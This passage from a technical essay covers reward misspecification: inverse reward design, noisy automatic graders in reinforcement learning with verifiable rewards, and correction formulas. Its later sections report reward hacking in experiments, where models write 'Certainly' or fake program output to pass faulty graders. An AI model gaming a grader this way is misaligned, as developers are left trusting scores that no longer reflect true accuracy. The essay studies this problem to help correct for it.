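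Latent utility Q-learning assumes that satisfaction rises with utility on average, and that a patient's weights are unrelated to the outcomes once we account for the patient's history. The second assumption fails if, for example, half the patients care only about pain and half only about fatigue, the records cannot distinguish the two groups, and a drug gives each patient 0.3 on the outcome they care about and 0.9 on the other. The patients' average utility is then 0.3, but multiplying average weights by average outcomes gives 0.6. Zitovsky and colleagues report highly competitive results, but only with simulated patients. In the back-pain simulations, they also assumed that their model of how preferences produce answers had the correct form, which may not hold for real patients.

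### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer chooses a reward with certain situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a learner treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. The learner needs a description of the situations and a prior distribution over possible true rewards. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

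P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp( k × true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces in training ),

where k is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over true rewards.

Suppose a hospital adopted its thirty-day symptom score when every available drug worked by slowing the disease. Rewarding symptom relief would then have led to the same treatments as rewarding long-term health, so the hospital's choice of score is no evidence of which one it wanted. If a new drug relieves symptoms without slowing the disease, a learner that uses inverse reward design will be uncertain about the drug's value, while one that takes the score literally will rate it highly.

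Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the designer's reward did not account for lava, which covered 5% of the test maps. The robot's beliefs about lava stayed at the prior because any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot thinks that a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and that crossing it would save three steps worth 1 each. A robot that maximises average reward will cross, because crossing gains 3 on average, but one that plans for the worst case will go around, because it could lose 7. In the experiments, robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally,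 even when they had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. They did less well when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier's output.

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. Its choice can also depend on which outcome counts as zero, as it did with the minimum score of an ensemble. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias, and that the method cannot be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

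One way to get more evidence is to ask for several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the learner looks for true rewards that would explain all of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be among the designer's options, so a designer limited to simple rewards can still provide evidence about a complicated goal.

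### Correcting a noisy grader

Developers can measure errors most directly in automatic grading. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers questions and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by comparing it with an answer key or running tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these graders. Graders that follow fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of how the answers are formatted. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as graders more often accept wrong answers, and one accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a maths test.

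If a grader accepts a share α of wrong answers and rejects a share β of correct ones, the earlier formula for faulty diagnoses becomes

average grade = α + (1 − α − β) × true accuracy.

If a grader accepts a fraction α = 0.1 of wrong answers and rejects a fraction β = 0.2 of correct ones, policies with true accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5 receive grades of 0.52 and 0.45, so the better policy still ranks first. But if the less accurate policy writes in a style that makes the grader accept 40% of its wrong answers, its grade rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 and it ranks first instead.

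Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections for known error rates. The backward correction solves the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (grade − α) / (1 − α − β).

With the rates above, an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, which restores the first policy's average of 0.6. The correction also doubles the variance of the rewards, which grows further as α + β approaches 1.

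The forward correction requires only β. It weights accepted answers by β and rejected ones by β − 1. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong answer has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct answers more likely because the probabilities sum to 1.

To estimate β, the developer has another grader check a random sample of the answers that the first grader rejected. Suppose the first grader accepts 40 answers and rejects 60, and the other grader checks six of the rejected answers and finds one correct. Then about ten of the 60 are probably correct, so β is about 10/(40 + 10) = 0.2. This assumes that all the accepted answers are correct and that the other grader makes no mistakes.

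If the error rates are the same for all answers, the uncorrected rewards push the model in the right direction on average, but 0.7 times as strongly as error-free rewards would. Standard training methods rescale the grades for each question, which would cancel the backward correction, so Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after that step. Across four language models, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six maths tests by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points compared with using a rule-based grader alone.

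Another test used a grader that rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training without correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, so the test did not include a style in which wrong answers passed more often, the condition that reversed the order in the example above.

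### What noise cost in experiments

Two recent studies examined errors that depend on the question or the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added faults to an accurate grader for arithmetic problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on maths problems with wrong answer keys. The table compares the results with those of training on accurate grades, and includes an experiment with random errors for contrast. The comparison is only rough because the models and tests differ.

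| Fault | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed grades for a random 40% of questions | −3.8 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | −21.3 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | −85.0 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Every answer key is wrong | −9.0 | Zhu and Kang |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although Gupta and Joshi report that another model collapsed when only 30% of the grades were reversed. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, rejecting correct answers in one common format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to use other formats.

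Accepting wrong answers did more damage. A model can write "Certainly" before a correct solution, so it learned to do this and kept most of its skill. To trigger the "python" fault, it learned to write text that looked like a program and invent the output. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the grader accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors it already tended to make. Earlier research had suggested that such keys did little harm, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong keys in that research's data were correct. When half the keys were wrong, training with existing remedies, including the forward correction, gave accuracy on one test more than three points lower than training on clean data. They also corrected 600 examples by hand from a dataset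 for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Rewards that carry no information can sometimes raise scores. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a maths test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found a clear improvement in this model, but little or none in a Llama model. The paper suggests that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model.

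Other researchers give different explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour the model can already produce. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. In any case, an improvement after training with a noisy grader does not show that the grades were informative, unless random grades produce a smaller improvement.

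### When the new policy changes the relation

Suppose a developer measures error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 when almost all of a model's answers are in the first style, and training then moves the model to the second style. The grade rises from 0.52 to 0.60. The backward correction, still using the old rates, gives an estimated accuracy that rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while the true accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

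Something similar happened in training with Egashira and colleagues' grader, which accepted any answer close enough to the correct number. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi also describe a grader without answer keys that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, although that study did not train a model against the grader. In another study they cite, however, incomplete software tests passed some wrong programs, but the problem did not get worse over 800 training steps.

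Earlier measurements are more likely to remain useful when a hospital changes only which patients receive an existing treatment. Surrogate regret depends on each treatment's effect on each type of patient, and a new assignment rule does not change those effects as long as the treatments and patients stay the same. But a surrogate index fitted to old drugs may fail for a new one that works differently. Similarly, a language model can produce new kinds of answers throughout training, so measurements of its earlier answers may not apply to the new ones.

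The obvious remedy is to keep measuring the latent utility. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using an accurate grader at every tenth step was enough to keep a model learning, though more slowly, when it would otherwise have stopped improving. Preventing collapse required the accurate grader at every second step, and even then the model continued to produce the pattern that fooled the faulty grader.
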